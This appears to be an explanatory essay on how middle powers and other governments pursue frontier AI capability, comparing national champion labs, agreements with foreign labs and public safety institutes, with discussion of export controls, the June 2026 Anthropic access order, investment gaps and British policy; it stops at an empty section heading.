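# National champions, foreign labs and public safety institutes: how countries seek frontier AI capability

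## What countries are choosing between

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Most of the strongest models come from a few American labs, with Chinese developers some months behind. Every other government must work out how its ministries, hospitals, armed forces and businesses will obtain these models, and who will set the terms. It can back a developer of its own, make agreements with foreign labs, set up a public body to test what foreign labs build, or do all three, as Britain does.

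The problem is sharpest for middle powers, countries with significant economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. Governments still have to decide which dependence they will accept and how much it matters to them that someone abroad could cut off the supply. The answer depends on how a model gets from its developer to its users.

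### From chip to user

The chain starts with chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, according to Chatham House. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, and chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments can stop supply here through export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or nationals. In 2025, for example, the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that firms build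 abroad with American technology, so buying from a third country does not always avoid the controls.

The industry calls chips and the data centres that house them "compute". Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A country without enough of its own rents from companies like these, which can stop renting to it. Chatham House explains that American authorities can also use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data they store abroad.

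Even a customer who foresees problems with a cloud provider may find it hard to leave. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, lists what moving an essential service to another provider can involve: rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. A state can keep full legal jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical way to change who runs it.

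Training comes next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in its network whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with more specialised examples and with rewards for good outputs. It needs less compute but a great deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

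Training produces a very large set of numbers, the connection strengths, which are called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on suitable machines, and everyone else needs the holder's permission to use it.

Some labs keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet and receive answers. The lab can close the customer's account, or its government can order it to. For years the US Commerce Department's published opinions held that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But in June 2026 the department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the American lab Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend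 access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the order from 12 to 30 June.

Other labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and nobody can take those copies back. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on closed ones, though still a form of dependence. A country still needs chips to run the model, and the developer may not release the weights of the next version.

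These cut-offs take effect at very different speeds. A chip embargo does its damage gradually because chips already installed keep working, while losing access to an API stops the work that depends on it the same day.

### Three arrangements

A national champion is a domestically controlled AI developer that its government backs with money, compute, contracts or favourable rules. Examples are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. A partnered lab is a frontier lab headquartered abroad that has an agreement with the government on access, investment or testing. A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their capabilities and risks. Its staff depend heavily on pre-release access, which is permission to examine a model before its release.

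Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech in October that AISI has over a hundred technical experts. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that a government without its own experts cannot carry out its decisions. He compared the present with the early factory age. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state hired inspectors to enforce them, starting with four for thousands of mills.

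HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published later that month, includes all three arrangements. It announces an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies, and an additional £120 million for AISI. It also announces a laboratory for detecting biological threats, to which the American labs OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their models). Narayan says in the same document, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," which leaves room for relying on it in part.

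Google DeepMind is another partner in that laboratory. DeepMind started in Britain and might have become its national champion, but Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. An ordinary takeover can thus leave a country hosting a foreign-owned lab instead of a potential champion. Many in Britain saw the sale as a vote of confidence at the time, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss.

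Few governments choose only one approach. Japan uses American cloud providers and frontier models while paying for Japanese-language models for its public services. A state-owned AI company in Saudi Arabia is building Arabic models, and the Saudi government also uses Huawei's cloud. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that real national AI systems are always hybrids and that policymakers lack the words to describe "partial sovereignty".

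### Four things a government may want

Arguments about these arrangements often go wrong because people want different things from them. One aim is use, which means getting the most capable models to doctors, engineers, soldiers and civil servants. Another is control, so that nobody abroad can switch the models off, change them or read what passes through them. A government may also want knowledge of the dangers, such as what a new model would let a hacker or a would-be poisoner do, and income from the profits, wages and taxes of an industry that it expects to be very large.

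A country can use AI, control it or earn income from it without doing the other two. A ministry that subscribes to an American model can use it but does not control it. If the ministry runs a weaker model on its own machines, it has control but gives up the best performance. A foreign-owned data centre can bring income to a host government that has no say over what runs inside.

| | Use of the best models | Control over them | Knowledge of their dangers | Share of the income |
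|---|---|---|---|---|
| National champion | Secondary aim | Main aim | – | Main aim |
| Partnered lab | Main aim | Limited, by contract | Where the agreement covers testing | Through local investment |
| Safety institute | – | – | Main aim | – |

The aims can also conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of rules that require companies to keep data inside the country, which may give regulators more control but can also limit research with foreign partners and even create security weaknesses. Building at home can free a country from dependence on a supplier, but a country that takes this too far risks falling behind the frontier and slowing its own growth.

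### The gap in money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, about a twenty-third as much. Britain came third with $5.9 billion, then France with $4.4 billion and Canada with $4.3 billion. Japan attracted $1.1 billion.

The Chinese figure understates national effort because it leaves out state money. Government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy goals, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. But that total is still less than American investors spent in 2025 alone.

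Spending on buildings and machines is larger still. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up five American technology companies' October forecasts for 2026 and gets a total of up to $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, while SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, may spend $88 billion. The technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total without SpaceX at $720 billion to $740 billion. Other tallies count Oracle as the fifth company instead of SpaceX. Much of the money, but not all of it, goes on AI.

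Britain has put £500 million behind its Sovereign AI Unit. Amazon will spend roughly that much every day this year.

A rich country could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that one leading system costs. But its government would also have to fund machines to serve the lab's users and, almost at once, work on a successor. This spending strains even the companies doing it. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital investment exceeded the cash from their operations.

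### The view from Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have frontier developers at home, so they worry less about obtaining models and more about staying ahead and deciding who else gets the technology. Chatham House finds that only these two countries seek to dominate the frontier. American policy is to bring critical infrastructure onshore, sell AI to trusted allies and keep advanced chips from rivals. Chinese policy emphasizes regime stability and control over data, and seems to prioritize spreading less advanced AI through everyday life.

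The United States and China also want other countries as customers or partners. The United States has gathered 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, into a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Chinese developers' open-weight models also cost other countries very little to adopt, which Brookings observes weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Neither country is self-sufficient. The American labs' chips come largely from Taiwan, and the machines that make those chips come from the Netherlands.

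### "Sovereign AI" and a map of the options

Governments often describe their goal as "sovereign AI", which strictly means a state's ability to obtain, run and shape AI without another state or company being able to stop it. Hardly anyone uses the term that strictly. Stanford HAI compares defining it to trying to "nail jelly to a wall". Its researchers distinguish a hard version, where every component is domestic, from a soft one, where the government keeps some strategic control over what it buys. Most countries can't achieve the hard version, and the soft version may give them a false sense of security because the vendor still has more leverage.

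Use of the term "AI sovereignty" varies even more than that suggests. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) shows how fuzzy the concept is by contrasting the European Union, where it has meant keeping foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work, with Malaysia, where it has meant hosting both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres so that the country can leave either provider. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has told other governments that they can have sovereign AI now by adopting American technology while their own champions develop. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, sums up this offer as "American companies build the AI stack, you buy it, and it's yours." Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all market "sovereign" products, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) concludes that these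 rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

Chatham House uses its own loose definition, a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. It is more specific about what a middle power might do, and sets out four approaches.

A country can specialise by becoming so good at one part of the supply chain that others cannot do without it, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. It is hard to guess which part will matter in the 2030s, and then to keep foreign buyers from acquiring it. Or a country can align with one superpower in return for access and investment. The United Arab Emirates, which had cheap energy and plenty of capital to bargain with, did this when it agreed to host the first foreign site of Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI leads. Chatham House describes alignment as a bet that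 the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

Countries can also share money, rules and bargaining power, as the European Union tries to do. Sharing makes it harder for anyone to isolate a single member, but it requires trust and collective discipline, and Chatham House still does not expect the EU to lead at the frontier. The last approach is to hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with domestic capability in a few critical areas, with Japan and Singapore as the models. Hedging takes a lot of technical skill and can make every supplier suspicious at once.

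The four approaches describe how a country relates to others, and each is compatible with more than one of the three arrangements. Chatham House advises even fully aligned countries to keep enough expertise at home to evaluate the foreign systems they use, which is part of a safety institute's work. It places Mistral and Cohere under sharing, as national champions that could also gain from cross-border projects. Britain is hard to place because it relies on American labs for its best models, as an aligned country would, but also puts smaller sums into domestic firms and chip design in case that access proves less dependable than it looks.

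## The case for a national champion

Supporters of national champions expect access to foreign AI to fail when a country most needs it. They argue that frontier AI will largely determine which countries are rich and well defended, that a foreign supplier can cut off access, and that a contract with the supplier does not bind the supplier's government. They conclude that a country needs at least one capable developer under its own law. Presidents and ministers make this argument, as do executives whose companies would receive public money.

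### The argument step by step

In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), Britain's technology secretary called AI the engine of "economic power and hard power". Arthur Mensch, who co-founded and runs Mistral, made the economic case to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence on 12 May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the chair introducing Mistral as an exception in generative AI. Mensch described the business as turning electricity into intelligence. According to the French Tech Journal's account of his testimony, whoever owns that conversion holds the most profitable part of the industry and can expand into the rest, while everyone else imports it. He told the committee that Europe could not rebuild a cloud industry by starting with cheap basic services, because their margins are too low to support growth.

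Not everyone shares this forecast. Chatham House notes that large American AI companies are prominent among those predicting a historic transfer of power, and that sceptics doubt both its timing and scale. If the sceptics are right, a country loses little by waiting and buying AI later.

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, which made it easier to argue that a supplier can withdraw its models. In the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*, the deputy Paul Midy asks what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent, or the take-off of their Rafale fighter jets, depended on a decision by Donald Trump. In the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, another deputy, Xavier Albertini, complains that tools used all over Europe stopped working overnight. Midy's comparison is stretched, because the order covered two models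 from one company and users could turn to other labs, while nobody can replace a nuclear deterrent that way. It works better as a warning about a wider order issued once armies and hospitals rely on American models.

George Williamson drew a more modest lesson. He took over Britain's Alan Turing Institute this year after running a unit that builds equipment for the spy agencies. "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control," he said in an interview reported by Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*. He said this matters in defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare, and that either commercial or political pressure could interrupt access.

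A carefully written contract would not solve this, because the company that signs it still has to obey its own government. The House of Lords Library describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google guarantee European customers that their data will stay in European data centres, and cites critics who reply that no such clause can override the American CLOUD Act. The critics' best evidence is from June 2025, when the legal director of Microsoft France told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He was speaking about the disclosure of data rather than the loss of a service, but the same reasoning applies, since an American lab can no more refuse an export order than a data request.

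The next argument is about ownership. Emmanuel Macron called AI a question of sovereignty at the Paris summit of February 2025 and later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", according to Chatham House. The French inquiry that heard Mensch, which adopted its findings in July after 45 hearings, likewise found France "vassalised" by American technology companies, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026). Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, wants democracies to stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems they control from end to end, according to Fortune (2026). In Britain's October package, HM Treasury quotes Narayan saying that the country must be able to "shape its own future", and the chancellor, John Healey, promising an approach that "defends our national interest".

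The argument so far shows only that a country needs some models that nobody abroad can take away, and a downloaded open-weight model already meets that need. A champion adds the ability to keep making new models, whatever foreign developers decide to release. The case for a champion therefore depends on how quickly the models a country already holds become too old to be useful.

### The £20 billion appeal

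In September 2026 a group of executives wrote an open letter to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, and to Narayan, asking for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI over five years. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the British AI lab Cosine coordinated the letter and that its signatories included senior figures from BT, Leonardo, Kainos and Telefónica Tech. The signatories wrote that countries without reliable compute and models of their own "risk becoming dependent on decisions, infrastructure and operating conditions determined elsewhere". They wanted a government plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support.

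*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the money would come through public investment, purchasing guarantees and co-investment with private firms. Most of the proposals concern chips, electricity, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. The signatories also asked for changes to planning and energy policy, a fast-track route for urgent public purchases, and support for British models in fields such as cyber security, defence and science.

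This is only partly a request for a champion, because a British data centre can run an American model as easily as a British one. The signatories also stand to gain from the programme. Cosine already trains its model on computing time that the government granted it, and several of the other firms sell the equipment and services that the programme would buy. Some signatories are foreign, including Leonardo, which is Italian, Telefónica, which is Spanish, and HPE, which is American. The letter is therefore weak evidence that £20 billion is the right amount, though its argument could still be right. That sum works out at £4 billion a year, eight times the entire Sovereign AI Fund.

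A month later UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, warned Healey that Britain could become a "vassal state". Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the government's separate schemes but complained that "nothing joins them together", according to *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026). UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that had disrupted banks, businesses and courts. That was a technical failure, which a British provider could also have, so it is a stronger argument for using several suppliers than for owning one.

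### What a champion lets a country control

The main gain is possession of the weights. If a domestic company holds them on domestic machines, no foreign government can order it to close an account. Customers can also run the model themselves. According to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*, Cosine says its planned model, Lumen Sovereign, will work entirely inside a customer's own systems. This matters to armed forces and intelligence agencies because they keep secret material on networks with no internet connection, where they cannot use a model that runs on a distant server. BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and several large banks have joined the group of companies advising Cosine.

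A foreign lab can also agree to install its model on a ministry's machines, but it must agree again for each new version, and an export order could stop the updates. With a national champion, the state can settle the terms under its own law and, if necessary, compel the company to keep supplying updates.

A domestic developer also chooses what its model learns from. Developers have far less text to train on in Cantonese, Korean or Indonesian than in English or Mandarin. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes Votee AI, a Hong Kong company that trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000. Its founder, Pak-Sun Ting, points out that schools, hospitals and the police in Hong Kong work in Cantonese, and says AI that leaves them out is "essentially useless" there. However, a country can get a model in its own language without controlling how it is trained. Humain,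 a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic model in September that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it.

A champion also brings income to its home country. The UK government says the purpose of its fund is "keeping expertise, decision making and economic value at home". A champion pays tax on its profits where it is based, and its engineers may go on to found other companies. Direct employment is small, though. Mistral, the largest European developer, has about 1,000 staff. Public backing also does not guarantee that the value stays in the country. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom of information requests to show that American owners hold more than a third of the companies that Britain's fund has supported.

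No national champion makes its country independent in chips. According to Computer Weekly, Macron called Mistral's newly announced cloud service, a rival to the American ones, "our fight for sovereignty", but the service would run on Nvidia processors. Cosine is training on Nvidia chips too. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) combines stronger domestic capability with "trusted partners". In November the state took a stake in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). But new chip designs still have to be manufactured, and the leading factories are in Taiwan.

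The officials in charge seem to accept this. In the FII Institute's *The Future of AI Is Built, Not Owned* (2026), Joséphine Kant, who heads ventures at the Sovereign AI unit, called AI technologies the "most globally interdependent object" that humanity may ever have made. A chip embargo could still slowly harm a country with a national champion, but the country would not suddenly lose its models.

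### How governments back a champion

A state can take an equity stake by buying shares in a company, which gives the company cash to hire and build. The state gains if the shares rise, and it may get a vote or a seat on the board. Sovereign AI, the British fund, offers between £1 million and £10 million on market terms. In April it announced a stake in Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, used to lead reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind (Sovereign AI, 2026). Even the fund's largest investments would cover only a small part of the cost of training one leading model. It is therefore backing new methods that need less compute, and it describes its interest in models in those terms.

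Governments can also give companies time on public supercomputers. This spares a company what is usually its largest bill, though it receives no money and the state keeps the machine. Alistair Pullen, Cosine's head, credits the Isambard supercomputer with removing a barrier that a start-up could not have afforded to overcome, according to the summary of his views in *Why a Nation Can't Outsource Its Frontier AI*. Britain offers up to a million GPU hours per company, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. A lab with 10,000 chips would use that up in just over four days, a fraction of the time a leading model takes to train.

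Governments can also support domestic firms by buying from them. A government contract gives a young company revenue and helps it show other buyers that its product works. In August, Britain opened the first competitions in a £100 million purchasing scheme for domestic AI firms, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Small firms often fail to win public contracts because they lack cash reserves or a track record, so the scheme allows upfront payment. Firms keep the intellectual property and can sell the result elsewhere. One competition, run with the Ministry of Defence, is for connecting frontier AI securely to defence systems, although the frontier model itself could well be American.

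*Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, from Cambridge University's ai@cam programme, argues that British policy neglects demand, and that money for infrastructure and research buys only temporary access to technology if public services keep choosing established foreign companies. Mensch wants governments to go much further. He told the French deputies that public spending is about half of Europe's economy, and Paperjam reports that he wants public purchasing to serve European businesses. Macron has called for the same thing under the name "European preference", according to Daily Sabah's *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025). Such a preference costs the treasury little at first, but if the domestic product is worse, doctors and civil servants have to work with it, and a company with guaranteed buyers has less reason to improve it.

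Limits on foreign takeovers protect what a government has paid for with the other tools. Britain passed the National Security and Investment Act in 2021, seven years after Google bought DeepMind. Under the Act, buyers must notify the government before they take more than a quarter of a company that does certain kinds of AI work, and ministers can block the deal or attach conditions. A government that uses this power often will make its start-ups harder to fund, because early investors usually earn their return by selling, and the richest buyers are American. Blocking a sale also can't stop people from leaving. Chatham House links the DeepMind sale to AI researchers steadily moving to the United States and out of British universities, largely for better pay. Britain's fund tries to attract people to the country with fast-track visas.

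A government that does not know which company to back can hold a contest. In South Korea, domestic teams are competing to build the best home-grown model in what the press has nicknamed the "AI Squid Game". The European Union limited its contest to companies established in the EU, under EU control and with a record in large-scale AI, according to Sunday CET. A contest lets officials judge results instead of promises, but it also divides scarce chips and engineers among teams that will mostly lose. Ownership rules cannot settle every question about control, since the EU's choice, Domyn, is building data centres in Italy with Nvidia and with G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi.

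### Starting with one field

Together, these tools provide far less than a frontier lab spends, so a new champion needs a way to compete on a smaller budget. Ross Taylor, an AI researcher who previously worked on Meta's language models, argued in June 2026 that a new developer can start in a narrow field such as coding and widen later. Coding suits this plan because businesses already pay for it and a computer can check much of the work by running the program against tests. In post-training, the test results serve as rewards, so the developer needs fewer people to grade answers.

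Cosine is trying something close to this. It began with coding agents (programs that write and correct software with little supervision) for heavily regulated customers, and is now building what it calls a sovereign model. Cosine says it starts from a proven "mixture of experts" design, a network made of many smaller parts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text. It adds more parts and continues the training, which costs much less than starting from scratch. The budget is 500,000 GPU hours, and the company aims to deliver the model in late 2026.

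Critics of this approach expect general models to overtake narrow ones. A general lab spreads its costs over customers in every field, and what its model learns in one field often helps in another. Each new release can erase a specialist's lead even if the lab wasn't trying to. Coding is also a risky field to start in, because the American labs compete hardest there. The University of Bristol notes that Fable 5, the model whose withdrawal made Lumen Sovereign look timely, is a frontier coding model.

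A defender of starting narrow can answer that the specialist does not have to beat Fable 5. A bank or defence contractor that must keep everything on its own machines cannot use a model on an American server, so it will compare Lumen Sovereign with the best open-weight model it can download. Price matters as well. In a technical report on its own model, Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers and accountants, compares it with general models by cost per test as well as by score, with particular attention to Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. The report covers maths, coding and writing as well as law and tax, which suggests that even a specialist's customers expect a broad range of skills.

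This answer works for a government that mainly wants assured service in a few sensitive places. That is Williamson's aim when he proposes smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups and says that Britain need not copy the frontier labs. But the answer fits badly with the opening claim that frontier AI decides economic and military strength. If that claim is right, a cheaper, weaker national model gives a country a secure supply of something that will not make it strong. Leicht accepts this in *The Moonshot*. He thinks the frontier probably is that important and America probably is that unreliable, so a country seeking real independence must compete by the methods already known to work. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He also concedes that middle powers have failed for years to get near the frontier, and that even xAI, with far more money than any of them has committed, now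 rents its compute to Anthropic.

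## The case for relying on foreign labs

The cases for importing AI and for building a national champion both assume that frontier models will shape a country's wealth and defence. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers cannot build such models and should buy them instead, on far better terms than they have now. It recommends that they spend their own money on using AI and on assets that foreign AI developers need. The essay accompanies a report that Leicht wrote with three others for an American think tank on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so he is recommending the same deal to both buyers and sellers.

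### Why buy instead of build

Leicht expects firms with weaker AI to lose customers to better-equipped rivals, much as a high-frequency trader loses money when a competitor's connection is microseconds faster. He also expects government offices to face a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges that they can't process without comparable tools, and security agencies to face attackers who use stolen models or open-weight ones close to the frontier. He admits all of this is uncertain, but thinks it likely enough that a responsible government should not plan to go without the best models.

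Building frontier AI takes capital, energy, chips, talent and enough paying customers to fund the next model. Leicht says the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. Britain's sovereign fund hopes to make up for this with methods that need less compute. Leicht doubts this will work, because searching for new methods also takes compute, and the big labs have introduced several of their own without losing their lead.

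Leicht is harsher about champions that aim lower, because they fail slowly. A government that has put a couple of hundred million into a lab and keeps hearing good news will wait another year before looking for alternatives. It will also be tempted to make its own offices use the product. Leicht jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log in to a home-grown substitute for Zoom, and then telephone each other. He would give such companies limited support, provided it does not hinder imports.

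This advice rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a country gains by specialising in whatever it gives up least to make, even if its trading partner is better at everything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $1 billion produces either 10 units of AI or 10 units of factory machinery in the United States, and either 1 unit of AI or 5 of machinery in a middle power. To make 1 unit of AI, the United States gives up 1 unit of machinery and the middle power gives up 5. If they trade 2 units of machinery for 1 of AI, the middle power can make 5 units of machinery, swap 2 of them for a unit of AI and keep the other 3. If it built the AI itself, it would have no machinery. The United States gains too, because it receives 2 units of machinery for a unit of AI that it gave up only 1 to make.

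The calculation assumes that American labs keep selling access to their AI and that the productivity figures stay the same. It also leaves out what happens if the country fights or competes with a rival that has better AI.

A country that imports AI must also earn enough to pay for it, which is why Leicht stresses using it well. He has since pointed out that a model that designs a medicine cannot run the clinical trials or build the factory, and that Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at such work.

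### How supply can go wrong

Middle powers now get most of their AI through open-weight models, API accounts and ordinary subscriptions. Leicht considers none of these reliable enough for such an important technology. The labs are young companies that still change their prices, products and preferred markets, and a customer on standard terms has little influence over these changes.

The mildest risk is that a lab raises its prices or stops offering the best version of its model, as any software vendor might. A customer can protect itself by building applications that can switch between models.

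A lab might also ration its service. Running AI for customers takes chips that the lab could use to train its next model or to serve customers in its own country, and buyers cannot stockpile AI as they can oil. Leicht compares this to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and notes that a supplier can always claim some shortage that the contract does not cover. A country can reduce this risk by buying from labs that run their models in several countries. It can also own enough compute to run models domestically, although that is expensive.

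The worst case is a complete cut-off of access, which he compares to Russia's conduct as an exporter. He called it a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. He wrote that before June 2026, when Washington cut off access to two models for eighteen days. He thinks a country cannot remove this risk, but it can keep secure data centres and suitable contracts for national-security work. European allies could also keep a developer like Mistral in business as a shared fallback.

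Leicht mainly proposes that a government sign a framework agreement with each major lab. The agreement would specify what the state itself receives and set guarantees for the contracts that private companies sign later. Existing agreements give countries much less.

### What existing agreements secure

Many governments begin with a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what both sides intend to do. Britain has published three with frontier labs. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to explore AI tools that help people find government services and to continue Anthropic's research with AISI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer, listing things the partnership "may include", such as exploring whether OpenAI might take part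 in British data-centre zones. Both texts end with a statement that they are "voluntary, not legally binding".

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more specific. British scientists will get priority access to DeepMind's research tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and the weather forecasting model WeatherNext. AISI will get "priority technical access" to DeepMind's frontier models. The arrangement lasts 36 months. But it too is voluntary and creates no financial commitments, so Google could withdraw any of this access without breaking the agreement. The only legally enforceable duty in it is to handle personal data lawfully, which Google must do anyway.

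So none of the three gives Britain a legal right to any model. The Australian Government, which signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026, calls such documents "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements" that signal its intentions. They can still lead to practical work. After signing its memorandum with Britain, Anthropic won the job of helping to build and pilot an assistant for the British government's website, starting with advice for job seekers.

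Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI builds AI infrastructure with friendly governments. The first project was Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. According to EnterpriseAM, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt site, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would run it. Foreign companies would therefore control how the computers in the UAE's data centres are used. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the whole population would receive ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which does not necessarily mean free subscriptions.

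The site also depends on American export licences. In July 2025, two months after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department did not then plan to approve Nvidia chips for G42, though it might approve them later (quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, 2025). G42 was due to get about a fifth of the chips in the wider deal.

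A country with land and electricity to offer could bargain for better access to models. Leicht has suggested that countries build data centres for American labs on the condition that any model sold in the United States is also sold to them. The labs would then have expensive equipment abroad and a reason to lobby Washington on the host country's behalf. This is plausible, but a lab that depends on its own government for licences and contracts may not lobby very hard.

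A purchase contract can bind a lab to a price, a minimum level of service and a period of notice before it withdraws a model, and the customer can sue if the lab fails to deliver. But a court will usually award money months later, which doesn't help a hospital that needs the service that day. These contracts also commonly excuse a supplier whose own government forbids delivery, which is the case that most worries governments relying on foreign labs.

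The strongest private arrangement puts the weights on the customer's own machines inside the country. A cut-off then stops only the updates, provided the software doesn't need permission from abroad to run. Labs have good reason to refuse this arrangement, because anyone who steals the weights has the product. A copy in a local data centre run by the lab is a much weaker safeguard, because the lab can still switch it off.

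| | Price rises | Rationing | A cut-off by the lab's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Hosted data centre | Little | Some, if the host reserves capacity | Little, beyond the lab's own interest in the site |
| Purchase contract | Good, until it expires | Compensation | Usually none |
| Weights on the customer's machines | Good, for that version | Good | The existing version keeps running |

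Only an agreement with the American government could restrain it. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to write down their access guarantees and the conditions under which either side may suspend them. The memorandum of understanding between the United States and Britain addresses some of this, providing for the promotion of chip, data centre and model exports and for closer work between AISI and its American counterpart. Leicht thought much of the wider deal pointed "in exactly the right direction", but it had stalled by the time he wrote. He has since come to prefer deals with companies, because an unrelated dispute can easily wreck a deal with the American government.

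### A foreign-owned lab in London

Unlike most countries that import frontier AI, Britain has a frontier lab headquartered in its capital. DeepMind stayed in London after Google bought it in 2014, although its ownership moved abroad.

Britain still benefits a good deal from DeepMind. The lab's engineers pay British taxes and sometimes leave to start British companies, as David Silver did. UKTN (2025) reported that DeepMind would open an automated laboratory in Britain to develop new superconducting materials. Google had already promised to invest £5 billion in British AI infrastructure and research, according to Fortune (2025). A government with its own experts can also learn much more from a lab across town than from one in California.

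But Google keeps the profits and the weights, and decides which models to release and to whom. Sir Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, signed the memorandum with Britain, but it names the company as Google LLC of Mountain View, California. An American export order would bind Google wherever its researchers work. If the order barred foreign nationals, as the one in June did, it might shut out some of the British engineers who had worked on the model, depending on the exemptions.

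Parliament can tax the London office, regulate it and demand information from it. But if Parliament tried to take control of the models, Google could move the work elsewhere, and many of the staff could follow.

Britain's loss from the sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014 is harder to judge. The country lost a chance at a national champion, though perhaps not a very good one. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to pay for its compute, and British investors and ministers have never offered anything close to what Google's parent company spends. Without Google's money, DeepMind might have stayed British but smaller, or sold itself to someone else.

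### Things to bargain with

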